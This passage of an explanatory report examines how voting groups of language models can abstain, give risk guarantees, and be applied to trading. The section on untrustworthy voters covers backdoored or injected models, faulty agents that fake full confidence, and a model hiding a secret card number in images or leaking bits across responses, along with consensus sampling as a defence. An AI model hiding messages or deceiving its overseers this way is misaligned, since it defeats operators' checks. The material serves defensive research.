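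In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital. All eight answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause outside hospitals. The search found documents on infections caught in hospital, and all eight new answers were *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was right.

Across the 746 questions, the majority changed its answer on 14.0% of the wrong cases and 4.2% of the right ones. Because far more cases were right to begin with, these percentages correspond to 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones, so most of the answers that changed had been right. Asking the model to reconsider without showing it any documents changed no answers, so the documents caused the changes.

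The researchers measured how well a score separates right from wrong answers by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The vote gives 0.5 here, which is no better than chance.

| Score for unanimous MedQA answers | Right answer scores higher |
|---|---|
| Vote | 0.500 |
| Agreement among the reasons | 0.587 |
| Answers that survive counter-evidence | 0.642 |
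| Both checks | 0.685 |
| Probability the model assigned to its own text | 0.680 |
| Both checks and the model's probability | 0.730 |

The two checks together did better than the vote but only slightly better than the model's own probabilities, which take no extra work to obtain when they are available. Searching for counter-evidence and asking again took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for the original answers.

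With the two checks and a 15% limit on the error rate, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, with an observed error rate of 9.0%. These figures are averages over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, and the error rate stayed below the limit in all 50.

However, only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The group could have given all of them and stayed within the limit, but it had too few calibration questions to prove this. By withholding 45% of them, it avoided about 63 wrong answers and gave up about 270 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. With 875 calibration questions, more than twice as many, the group could answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions under the same limit. It could also guarantee a limit of 10%, but only by cutting the share it answered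 to 21.9%.

### Limits that no method can avoid

If a group is wrong more often than its limit allows, it has to withhold some answers however good its method is. Let μ be its error rate when it always answers. In the best case, it withholds only wrong answers, and it still has to withhold at least a share

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all cases. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) attributes this result to Kotte. A group that is wrong 30% of the time and wants a limit of 10% must withhold at least 22%. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, 79.0% of ProbeGuard's unanimous first-round answers were wrong, so a limit of 15% would require it to withhold at least 75% of them.

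The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies models that write database queries, and finds that the labels that mark a query right or wrong determine the reported risk. If an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a guarantee based on it limits disagreement with the key, not actual mistakes. For trades, the firm must decide whether a right trade is one that made any profit or one that beat holding cash, and the guarantee covers only the definition it chooses.

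### An average can hide a bad subgroup

A group can keep its error rate within the limit overall but exceed it for one kind of case. In the ProbeGuard experiment, the 15% limit held across all the unanimous questions, but the observed error rate was 19.1% in emergency medicine and 4.0% in endocrinology. The exact emergency rate is uncertain because it comes from only 42 unanimous questions. Still, a hospital that used the system only in its emergency department could not rely on the overall guarantee.

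Set coverage has the same problem. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of African-language texts in which a single conformal threshold met its 90% target on average but kept the right answer for only 77.5% of the Somali texts. Setting a separate threshold for each language, with 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, restored coverage.

Withholding uncertain answers can raise the error rate for one group while lowering it overall. This happens when a model is confidently wrong about that group, as in the following invented example.

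| | Wrong if it always answers | Wrong after withholding uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 700 (4%) |
| Rare cases | 30 of 100 (30%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| All cases | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 55 of 760 (7%) |

Viewed alone, the last row suggests that the system had improved. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this effect in practice. It also found that withholding answers can still work well if the model was already equally accurate on all groups.

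### The same threshold can act less often for some groups

Even if the error rate is low for every group, a single threshold may cause many more missed opportunities for some groups than for others. Yao and colleagues tested this with three commercial services that return a probability for each possible answer. They sent each service 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages, and let it act only when its leading answer had a probability of at least 0.9. One service, gpt-6-luna, correctly identified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so it would have acted only on the English version.

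| Service | Acts on English | Acts on Swahili | Acts on Swahili translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 58% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 72% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 76% |

When the services acted, they were wrong at most 8.2% of the time in any language. But among requests they interpreted correctly in both English and another language, they acted on the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Translating the requests first reduced this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

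When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to give a 5% error rate on past requests, the services still acted more often in English, by 17 to 19 percentage points. The error rate on new requests also exceeded 5% about half the time, as expected from thresholds with no safety margin. Learn-then-Test adds such a margin, but with 300 labelled requests per language it found an acceptable threshold in only 63%, 55% and 11% of attempts for the three services.

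*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal action rates at every threshold only if the confidence scores have the same distribution in each group. Unequal action rates can still cause harm when the remaining cases go to a human. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so their members more often depend on an unaided human decision.

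### When new cases differ from old ones

All of these guarantees assume that calibration cases and new cases come from the same source, so a change in the mix of cases is enough to break them. Suppose a group is wrong on 4% of the easy cases it answers and 20% of the hard ones. If 80% of its answered cases are easy, its selective risk is 7.2%, which is within a limit of 10%. If that share falls to 40%, the risk rises to 13.6%, even though the voters are no worse on either kind of case.

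Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They set a 10% error limit for three small models on school science questions and repeated the test 500 times with different calibration questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions. Even without a change, it exceeded the limit in about 10% of trials, although the method aims for at most 5%. One possible reason is that the method, unlike Learn-then-Test, doesn't correct for trying 100 thresholds.

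The remedy is to guarantee the limit separately for easy, medium and hard questions. If the selective risk is below 10% in every group, no change in the mix of questions can push the average above 10%. With separate guarantees, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials of the test in which the mix did not change. But Qwen3-4B's action rate fell from 85% to 48% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 70% to 48%, while their error rates fell to about 2%, much lower than the limit required. The remedy also works only for groups that the operator has defined.

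Another approach is to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. If law questions made up 10% of the calibration set but make up half of the new cases, each old law question should count five times as much as it normally would, and the others should count less. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by measuring how similar the prompts are in meaning. On the MMLU benchmark, this method kept the right answer more often than standard conformal prediction when the subject changed.

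Weighting can't help if the past cases include nothing similar to the new ones. It can also fail if similar cases now have different answers, as when a market changes and a signal that used to predict profits starts to predict losses. Weighting can't correct for a developer's update to one of the models either, because the model's old scores no longer predict its behavior. The firm has to collect new scores before the guarantee applies again.

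## What if some of the voters cannot be trusted?

An untrustworthy voter can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can vote wrongly exactly when its vote matters. A voter may be untrustworthy because an attacker tampered with the model during training or planted instructions in a document it reads. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes two kinds of failure in computer systems. A fail-stop component stops working in a way that other components can detect. A Byzantine component may do anything, including sending false answers. Here, a faulty voter means a Byzantine one. The other voters are sound, meaning they try to answer correctly but can still be wrong.

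### How many faulty voters a quorum can withstand

As with the sensors that shut down an industrial plant, a quorum can guard against errors in both directions. If up to f of n voters are faulty, they can neither force an action alone nor block one that all the sound voters support, as long as the quorum q satisfies

$$f<q\le n-f, \qquad\text{which is possible only if}\qquad n\ge 2f+1.$$

For a panel of five, the limits are as follows.

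| Yes votes required | Faulty voters needed to force an action | Faulty voters needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a quorum of three out of five voters, two faulty voters can't force a trade or block one that the other three support. Unanimity gives the best protection against a forced trade, but it gives every faulty voter a veto. This veto is hard to notice because a faulty voter can use it by answering "don't know", which looks like caution. With a majority of votes cast, a single faulty yes can force a trade if the other four voters abstain.

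These limits assume that the firm counts the votes. If the voters have to settle the result among themselves, a faulty voter can tell different voters different things. The group can then withstand faulty voters only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, unless voters can sign their messages.

The number f also has to include every voter that one attacker could control. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, points out that if all the agents checking a result run on one compromised model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated and the extra checks stop helping. If three of a firm's five voters run on the same company's model, one successful attack on that company gives the attacker a majority. To withstand such an attack with a quorum of three, the firm should take no more than two votes from any one company's models.

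### Sound voters make mistakes too

A quorum just large enough to withstand the faulty voters can fail if a sound voter also makes a mistake. Withstanding f faulty voters and e mistakes by sound voters takes at least 2(f + e) + 1 voters, so five voters can withstand one of each. But if the four sound voters each have a 0.7 chance of being right and their errors are independent, they make at most one mistake only 65% of the time.

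Suppose one of the firm's five voters is faulty. It knows which trades are good and always votes the wrong way. Half of the trades are good. A good trade earns 1 and a bad one loses 3. The results are averages over all the trades the firm considers.

| Votes required | Good trades made | Bad trades made | Average result | Average result if all five are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 65% | 35% | −0.197 | +0.174 |
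| Four | 24% | 8% | −0.006 | +0.218 |
| Five | 0% | 0.8% | −0.012 | +0.080 |

One faulty voter removes all the profit, whichever quorum the firm chooses. Adding four sound voters restores most of that profit. With nine voters, one of them faulty, and a quorum of six, the firm earns 0.189 per trade.

Few attackers know for certain which trades are good. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, assume that a faulty voter knows only its own honest judgement and can report the opposite. They studied sensors that vote on whether a signal is present, but the same mathematics applies to models. If each voter is faulty with probability α and reverses its vote, a vote is right with probability

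$$p-\alpha(2p-1).$$

At competence 0.7 and α = 0.2, each vote is right with probability 0.62, and a majority of five is right with probability 0.717 instead of 0.837. At α = 0.5, each vote is right with probability 0.5, so the votes carry no information under any quorum. An attacker who controls more than half of the voters would be mistaken to reverse all of their votes, because the group could learn to do the opposite of what the majority recommends. An attacker with 60% of the voters can remove all information by reversing five in six of their votes.

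Kailkhura and colleagues also show that an attacker who doesn't know the quorum can sometimes do more harm with a strategy other than reversing votes. When only one trade in twenty is good, a faulty voter raises the average error of the votes most by approving every trade. The firm can detect this attack by counting how often each model approves.

### Voters that overstate their confidence

Some voting schemes give more weight to voters that say they are confident, which a faulty voter can exploit. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models using such a scheme could withstand six malicious agents out of seven on school mathematics problems. That is far more than any quorum can tolerate, so it is possible only if something other than the number of votes distinguishes the malicious agents from the rest.

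In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the scheme relies on malicious agents reporting their confidence honestly. They tested it with four strong models, two weaker ones and one faulty agent that always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, exchanging answers lowered the agents' average accuracy from 69% to 14%. On 500 mathematics problems with smaller models, accuracy fell from 57% to 46%.

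In the alternative method, each agent scores the other agents' answers itself and ignores the confidence they report. It discards up to three answers that score below its own, revises its answer using the rest, and repeats this for six rounds. Average accuracy stayed at about 69% on the common-sense questions and rose from 56% to 62% on the mathematics problems.

In another test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in a mathematics competition before any discussion, while three faulty agents gave false answers. After discussion, the sound agents were right 10% of the time under the confidence scheme and 93% under the new one. A simple majority vote on all seven first answers would have been right every time, because four of them were always correct. It would also have taken only seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for six rounds of scoring and revising.

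Discussion can also stop a group from reaching any decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), small Qwen models had to agree on any number between 0 and 50. Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. For the larger of the two models, mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might exist lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding real ones lowered it further, mostly because the groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on an invalid result. But the researchers had told the faulty agents to prevent agreement, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could steer a group to a particular answer.

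### Why counting fails for text and code

A firm can count votes on whether to make a trade, but not on how to write the program that carries it out. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally good solutions and each sound model picks one at random. Any two of these models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the same program, so almost every program gets only one vote.

Even short lists can differ a great deal between runs. *HALTT* (2026) used two Gemini models to filter words for a historical lexicon of hate speech. The lists from two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20% on average, and lists from single runs of the two models by about 5%. The project pooled ten runs of each model and kept the words that appeared in both pools. This method works for a list, whose items can be compared one by one, but not for a program whose parts depend on each other.

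The firm could instead ask several models to approve or reject one finished program, but Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that some harms provably can't be found by inspection. A program can contain a hidden vulnerability, and an image can carry a secret message without looking any different. They therefore compare how likely each model was to produce the output. A language model can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. If a faulty model hides a message in an image, it usually gives that image a much higher probability than sound models do.

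### How consensus sampling works

The operator chooses the number s of models, out of k, that it assumes to be sound, and the maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and has it write a candidate output.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have written this candidate.
3. It releases the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
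4. If it rejects the candidate, it starts again. After R rejections it does nothing, which the paper calls abstaining.

A faulty model can make a harmful output likely to be drawn, but it can't raise the probabilities that the sound models assign to that output. Suppose there are two sound models and one faulty one, s is 2, and the three possible outputs are a, b and u, where u is unsafe.

| Output | Sound model 1 | Sound model 2 | Faulty model | Chance of being drawn | Chance of release if drawn | Chance of release per round |
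|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.682 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.20 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

For a, the two lowest probabilities are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. All three average 0.367, and dividing 0.25 by 0.367 gives 0.682. For u, the two lowest probabilities are both zero, so the system never releases it. If the system picked a model at random instead, it would release u a third of the time.

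The last column adds up to Z = 0.45, the chance that a round ends with a release. The system does nothing 55% of the time with one round, 30% with two, 17% with three and 5% with five.

### Why the risk is limited

Let g(y) be the average of the s lowest probabilities for an output y, and f(y) the average of all k. The system draws y with probability f(y) and releases it with probability g(y)/f(y), so the chance of releasing y in any one round is g(y). Adding this up over all outputs gives Z. The rounds are independent, so

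$$\Pr[\text{do nothing}]=(1-Z)^R.$$

Over R rounds, the chance of releasing y is at most R times g(y). Now take any set U of unsafe outputs, and let S be the s models least likely to produce something in U. For each output, the s lowest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities from the models in S. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{release something in }U]\le R\sum_{y\in U}g(y)\le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U),$$

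where p_i(U) is the probability that model i produces an unsafe output. In words, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to know which models those are, or to define what counts as unsafe.

If each sound model in the example had a 0.001 chance of writing u, the limit for five rounds would be 0.5%, and the actual risk would be about 0.2%. The actual risk is lower because the system usually stops before the fifth round. The paper's results also imply that the risk never exceeds 1/Z times the average risk of the safest models, however many rounds the system has. In the example, 1/Z is 2.2.

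Choosing s is like choosing a quorum. With s = 1, the guarantee holds if at least one model is sound, but a faulty model can veto everything by giving zero probability to whatever the others write. With s = k, the system releases the first candidate every time, so a single faulty model can get a harmful output released. If more than half of the models are sound, a suitable s protects against both problems.

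### When sound models disagree completely

Suppose the first sound model always writes a, the second always writes b, and the faulty one still writes u. At least two of the three models now give every output a probability of zero. Z is therefore zero, so the system does nothing no matter how many rounds it has.

No better rule exists under the same assumptions. The three models look alike from their probabilities alone, and any of the three outputs could be the harmful one. A rule that sometimes released a would release something that two models, perhaps the two sound ones, would never write. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that no other rule improves on consensus sampling's worst-case risk without more often releasing no output.

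The drawback is that the group may reject an excellent answer because only one model could have produced it. The paper defends this trade-off with a case from cryptography. The US standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which seemed the best design available, and it later emerged that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor.

Partial disagreement is the more common problem. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 0.9 for the sound models in the example. With three models and s = 2, Z is at least half the overlap of the sound models. If their overlap is 0.01, Z can be as low as 0.005. At that Z, the system needs about 600 rounds to reduce its chance of doing nothing to 5%, and its risk can be 190 times that of the sound models.

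In long texts, small differences in style can add up until models have almost no overlap, even if they were trained the same way. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the output while the larger models only give it short hints or check the result. Overlap is also higher when the form of the answer is tightly restricted, as with a chemical formula.

### Tests with hidden messages

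The paper's first experiment used strings of 64 random bits instead of language models. Two sound sources produced nearly uniform strings, and a faulty one set up to 16 of the bits to encode a secret. Consensus sampling did little against a one-bit secret, which a sound source produces by chance about half the time. It suppressed longer secrets much more. For 16 bits and five rounds, the guarantee limits the risk of outputting the secret to about one in 9,000.

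The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images from tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid an invented credit card number in its images. A decoder could read the number from all 150 altered images.

| Rounds allowed | Did nothing | Predicted by the formula | Released a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0% |
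| 3 | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The predictions follow from Z = 0.5, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Independent models would overlap less, so the system would more often do nothing. The faulty source was unusually easy to catch, since it gave its own image a probability of one. The experiment used only 30 prompts, so its results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, and it doesn't show that the method is practical for independently built models.

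### Where the guarantee stops

Consensus sampling is useful only against harms that a sound model almost never causes. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gave jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, as an example the method suits poorly. If jailbreaks work on today's models perhaps 5% of the time, limiting the risk to ten times that rate gives little protection. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once. The method is better suited to backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

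If all the models share a flaw, the method offers no protection. For example, if three identical models each write vulnerable code 30% of the time, they agree on every probability. The system therefore releases the first candidate, which is vulnerable 30% of the time.

The operator also needs the true probabilities. Suppose the two sound models give u a probability of 0.001, and the faulty model always writes u but its reported probability is also 0.001. Because all three figures are equal, the system releases u whenever it draws u, which happens a third of the time in the first round alone. The operator therefore has to calculate the probabilities from the model itself rather than rely on figures from an untrusted supplier. This is difficult with commercial models whose developers don't provide the necessary access.

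The guarantee covers one response at a time, so risk can accumulate over many responses. If sound models cause a harm once in a million responses, five rounds allow a risk of five in a million per response, which adds up to as much as 5% over 10,000 responses. Hidden messages can also be spread across responses. A faulty model can influence only which of R candidates the system releases, or whether it releases any. These R + 1 possibilities can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With five rounds, this is about 2.6 bits per response, so in the worst case 26 responses could leak the 67-bit card number.

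### Removing the option to do nothing

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling does nothing too often. Their version runs the same R rounds, but if it rejects every candidate, it releases one of them anyway. It shortlists the candidates that came closest to acceptance, then picks the one whose k − s largest probabilities have the highest sum.

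In the example with outputs a, b and u, this brings back the risk that the original method eliminated. With one round, the new version releases whatever it draws, so it releases u a third of the time, compared with about 1.7% of the time with five rounds. If the sound models disagree completely, it has no basis for choosing among a, b and u but releases one of them anyway.

The paper's safety proof includes a term for these cases, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the final choice is unsafe, and treats it as negligible. That is reasonable when the models overlap a lot and R is large. But with Z = 0.005 and five rounds, (1 − Z)^R is 0.975, so almost every output comes from the final choice, whose risk the proof neglects.

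*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also reports simulations in which the "safe rate" rose about fivefold on average. This rate is the share of all requests that end with an output from a sound model, so doing nothing lowers it. The following figures are for groups in which a minority of the models were faulty.

| | Output from a sound model | Output from a faulty model | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
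| Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| New version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |

The new version released more than twice as many outputs from faulty models as the old one, although they made up a smaller share of everything it released (17% compared with 28%). If doing nothing causes no harm, the new version does more net good than the old one only when the harm from a faulty model's output is less than about 6.7 times the benefit from a sound model's output. The measure counts every output from a faulty model as unsafe, even one that a sound model would have been just as likely to write.

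## Does voting with an option not to trade limit losses in markets?

Refusing trades usually limits losses, because money held in cash doesn't fall with share prices. It is much less clear whether language models' votes identify the right trades to refuse, and no published trading study appears to separate the effect of choosing which trades to refuse from the effect of trading less.

Voting with an option to do nothing suits trading because a firm can decline almost any new trade and give up only the gain it would have made, less the interest on its cash. Results also come quickly, so the firm can build up the record it needs to choose a quorum. But whether a single trade makes money is a noisy measure of whether the trade was sensible.

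### Trading costs raise the threshold

Suppose a share will rise or fall by s percent, and buying it and selling it again costs c percent. A right trade then gains s − c and a wrong one loses s + c. If doing nothing costs nothing, the payoff threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{s+c}{2s}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{c}{2s}.$$

With a 1% move and costs of 0.2%, a right trade gains 0.8% and a wrong one loses 1.2%, so the trade needs a better than 60% chance of success. The table shows how large a lead the votes need if errors are independent and rises and falls are equally common.

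| Price move | Chance of success needed at a cost of 0.2% | Lead needed at competence 0.7 | Lead needed at competence 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 1 vote | 3 votes |
| 1% | 60% | 1 vote | 6 votes |
| 0.4% | 75% | 2 votes | 14 votes |
| 0.2% | 100% | never trade | never trade |

The last column is probably closer to real markets. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) scored 9,101 purchases and sales by six language models against a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and found that 50% turned out well over the next five trading days. If voters have a competence of 0.5, no lead in the vote is large enough to justify a trade.

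On a prediction market, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the threshold for buying is the price plus the fee, so a panel needs information that the price doesn't already reflect. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) models the fees of the US exchange Kalshi, which charges 1.75 cents for an immediate purchase at 50 cents, so the buyer needs a better than 51.75% chance of winning. At a price of 80 cents, the fee is 1.12 cents and the threshold is 81.12%, so a panel with 75% confidence in the event should not buy.

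### Holding a share is different from staying out

A firm that owns no shares can't lose money on them by doing nothing, but a firm that already owns shares still loses money if the price falls. A model's answer of "hold" may mean either buying nothing or keeping shares already owned, and some tests don't distinguish between the two.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test called Agent Market Arena, in which models answer buy, sell or hold once a day. The instructions define "hold" as keeping the current position, but the scoring formula gives it a return of zero. If a model buys a share on Monday and holds on Tuesday while the price falls 5%, a real account loses 5% but the formula records no loss. This can make cautious models look safer than they are.

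Blocking a sale can increase the amount at risk, because the account keeps shares it would otherwise have sold. In *AStockArena* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made 96 trades and earned 4.85%. The paper then substituted "No Trade" for 41 trades that its checks had flagged and replayed the rest. The return rose to 38.28%, but 28 of the 41 trades were sales, and the change also prevented 22 other orders from going through. The higher return therefore reflects a different series of holdings and doesn't measure how bad the 41 trades were.

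The number of votes required to sell matters most when news breaks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models 300 shares each and showed them imitations of past hoaxes. After a false press release, all three sold everything in every trial, so even a unanimity requirement would not have prevented the sale. After two other false reports, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of trials, while the third model, Luna, held in 318 of 324 and usually answered that the news needed confirmation. Majority voting would have led to a sale, but requiring unanimity would usually have prevented it. If the news had been true, however, requiring unanimity would have left the firm holding shares as their price fell.

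### Quorums, second opinions and vetoes

In the simplest design, each model chooses between buying, betting on a fall and doing nothing, and the firm trades only if enough models choose the same action. Five voters can split 2–2–1, so the firm should decide in advance not to trade on such a vote.

Another design, called meta-labelling, uses one model to predict the direction of the price and a second to judge whether that prediction is reliable. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) credits the idea to Marcos López de Prado and calls the share of predictions that the second model approves the execution rate, which is another name for the action rate. Suppose the first model proposes 100 trades, of which 55 are right, and the second approves 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The firm then makes 61 trades and is right on 63% of them. If the price moves 1% each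 time and each trade costs 0.2%, making all 100 trades loses a total of 10% of one trade's stake, while making only the 61 approved trades gains 3.8%. The second model can learn when the first tends to fail only from a record of the first model's past predictions.

A firm can also give a risk manager a veto. This works best when the risk manager checks something that the traders don't, such as how much the firm has already invested in one industry. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary program blocks any order that breaks fixed safety rules. The block works even when every model is confidently wrong. In the system in *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025), a language model instead receives estimates of possible losses and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The model can weigh the risk against the expected gain, but it can also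 ignore the estimates.

Vetoes are still rare. Of the 17 multi-agent systems that Hua and colleagues reviewed, only two have an explicit step that can block an action, while 15 combine several outputs into one decision. Five select among agents or their outputs and three use debate, with some systems using more than one of these methods. Systems often combine outputs by having one model summarise the others' reports, which need not involve counting votes. Hua and colleagues recommend testing these mechanisms under the same settings, which would show whether a veto does better than a stricter vote.

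### Smaller positions when the vote is split

A firm can also trade on a split vote but risk less money. *Amortized Neural Filtering for Calibrated Posteriors in Statistical Arbitrage* (2026) uses a standard rule from portfolio theory, which sets the position in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{expected price change}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

The total variance includes uncertainty about the estimate itself. If doubt about the estimate doubles it, the position halves.

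This rule can beat an all-or-nothing one. Suppose half of a firm's opportunities have strong votes and an expected gain of 0.8% after costs, and the other half have weak votes and an expected gain of 0.2%. In both cases, the result of a full position has a standard deviation of 2%. The rule then makes positions on weak votes a quarter the size of those on strong votes.

| Rule | Average gain per opportunity | Standard deviation | Gain per unit of risk |
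|---|---|---|---|
| Full position on every vote | 0.50% | 2.00% | 0.25 |
| Full position on strong votes only | 0.40% | 1.41% | 0.28 |
| Full on strong votes, a quarter on weak ones | 0.425% | 1.46% | 0.29 |

Refusing the weak trades gives up their small gains, while making them in full adds too much risk for what they earn. The quarter positions earn some of the gain and add little risk. They are only slightly better than refusing the trades here, and a fixed fee per trade could remove that advantage. When the expected gain after costs is negative, the best position is still zero.

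Position sizing also relies on the votes being informative. If a unanimous panel is often wrong because its members share errors, the firm will often place its largest bets on bad trades.

### TrustTrade

The most detailed test of agreement in trading comes from Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*. Their system, published in March 2026, looks for agreement about the evidence before a single model decides on the trade. Several models separately write reports on a company's finances, its market data, the news and public sentiment. The system divides each report into individual claims and compares claims from different reports using

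$$s=\lambda\, s_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\lambda)\,e^{-|x-x'|/\sigma},$$

where the first term measures similarity in meaning, x and x′ are the numbers in the two claims, σ sets how quickly agreement falls as the numbers move apart, and λ sets the weight of each part.

For example, suppose two reports put a company's sales growth at 12% and 13%. With a similarity in meaning of 0.95, σ of 2 percentage points and λ of 0.5, the claims score 0.78. If the second report gave 20%, the score would fall to 0.48. The system links claims that score above a threshold and collects linked claims into groups. It then rates each group by the share of models that support it and by how similar its claims are. Groups with high ratings become part of the main evidence for the trading decision, while those with low ratings have less influence.

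Voting can catch a number that one model has invented, but not a false news story that all the models have read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can also suppress a correct claim that only a minority of models report.

They tested the system on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024, using GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4. They compared it with single models, simple trading rules, buying and holding, and 19 students and faculty members at Harvard. The table gives average returns and maximum drawdowns (the largest fall from an earlier peak). The last column is calculated from the other two.

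| Traders | Return | Maximum drawdown | Return divided by drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single models that invested all their money | 29.6% | 12.1% | 2.4 |
| Single models that could invest part of it | 12.5% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Several models, without selective consensus | about 10% | about 3% | 3.3 |
| Several models, with selective consensus | about 26% | about 8% | 3.3 |

Selective consensus raised the return but more than doubled the drawdown. The ratio between them barely changed, as one would expect if the system had simply put more money into shares. Conflicting reports may have made the trading model cautious, and removing the conflicts may have made it invest more. The results don't show whether the system chose better times to trade. Similarly, in the first two rows, investing only part of the money reduced gains and losses by about the same proportion.

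Other parts of the system did more to limit losses. A fixed program that summarised price trends raised the return by about 1% and slightly reduced the drawdown. A memory of past trades and their results reduced the drawdown further but slightly lowered the return. In a separate test of a single-model system, adding a risk manager did not consistently help, because its decisions mostly matched the trader's.

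Li and colleagues also ran the system day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026, using only information available at 1 p.m. each day. It earned more with less risk than the simple rules and the single models, each of which did best on a different share. But the test covered only seven weeks and three large technology companies, and the researchers leave transaction costs to future work.

### How language models have traded live

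*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models live, so they couldn't know future prices. The models divided money between cash and 15 US stocks and funds for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. All of them gained between 1.8% and 6.3%, and the largest drawdown was 3.5%. On the prediction market Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money over the same period, and the worst lost 58%. The simulation charged no trading costs.

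The models seldom kept much money out of the market. Their average cash share fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days in late August, as technology shares rose. On 10 October, when most of the shares dropped sharply, every model lost money, and most then moved into cash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had moved into cash beforehand, lost the least that day but had the second-lowest return of the 21 models over the whole test.

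In Agent Market Arena, Qian and colleagues tested actual votes by running four trading systems on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum in August and September 2025. They tried each system with each of five language models and also scored the five models' majority vote. The table averages the published results over the four assets.

| System | Return, average model | Return, vote | Drawdown, average model | Drawdown, vote |
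|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 3.8% | 4.9% | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| TradeAgent | −4.6% | −4.1% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepFundAgent | 0.7% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 7.5% |

The vote earned more than the average model in three of the four systems and had a smaller drawdown in two of those three. But buying and holding the four assets returned 14.8% on average, with a drawdown of 13.4%. Across the three systems, the votes beat buying and holding in only three of the 12 combinations of system and asset, all involving BioMarin, whose shares fell. In the fourth system, HedgeFundAgent, all five models produced identical results, so voting changed nothing.

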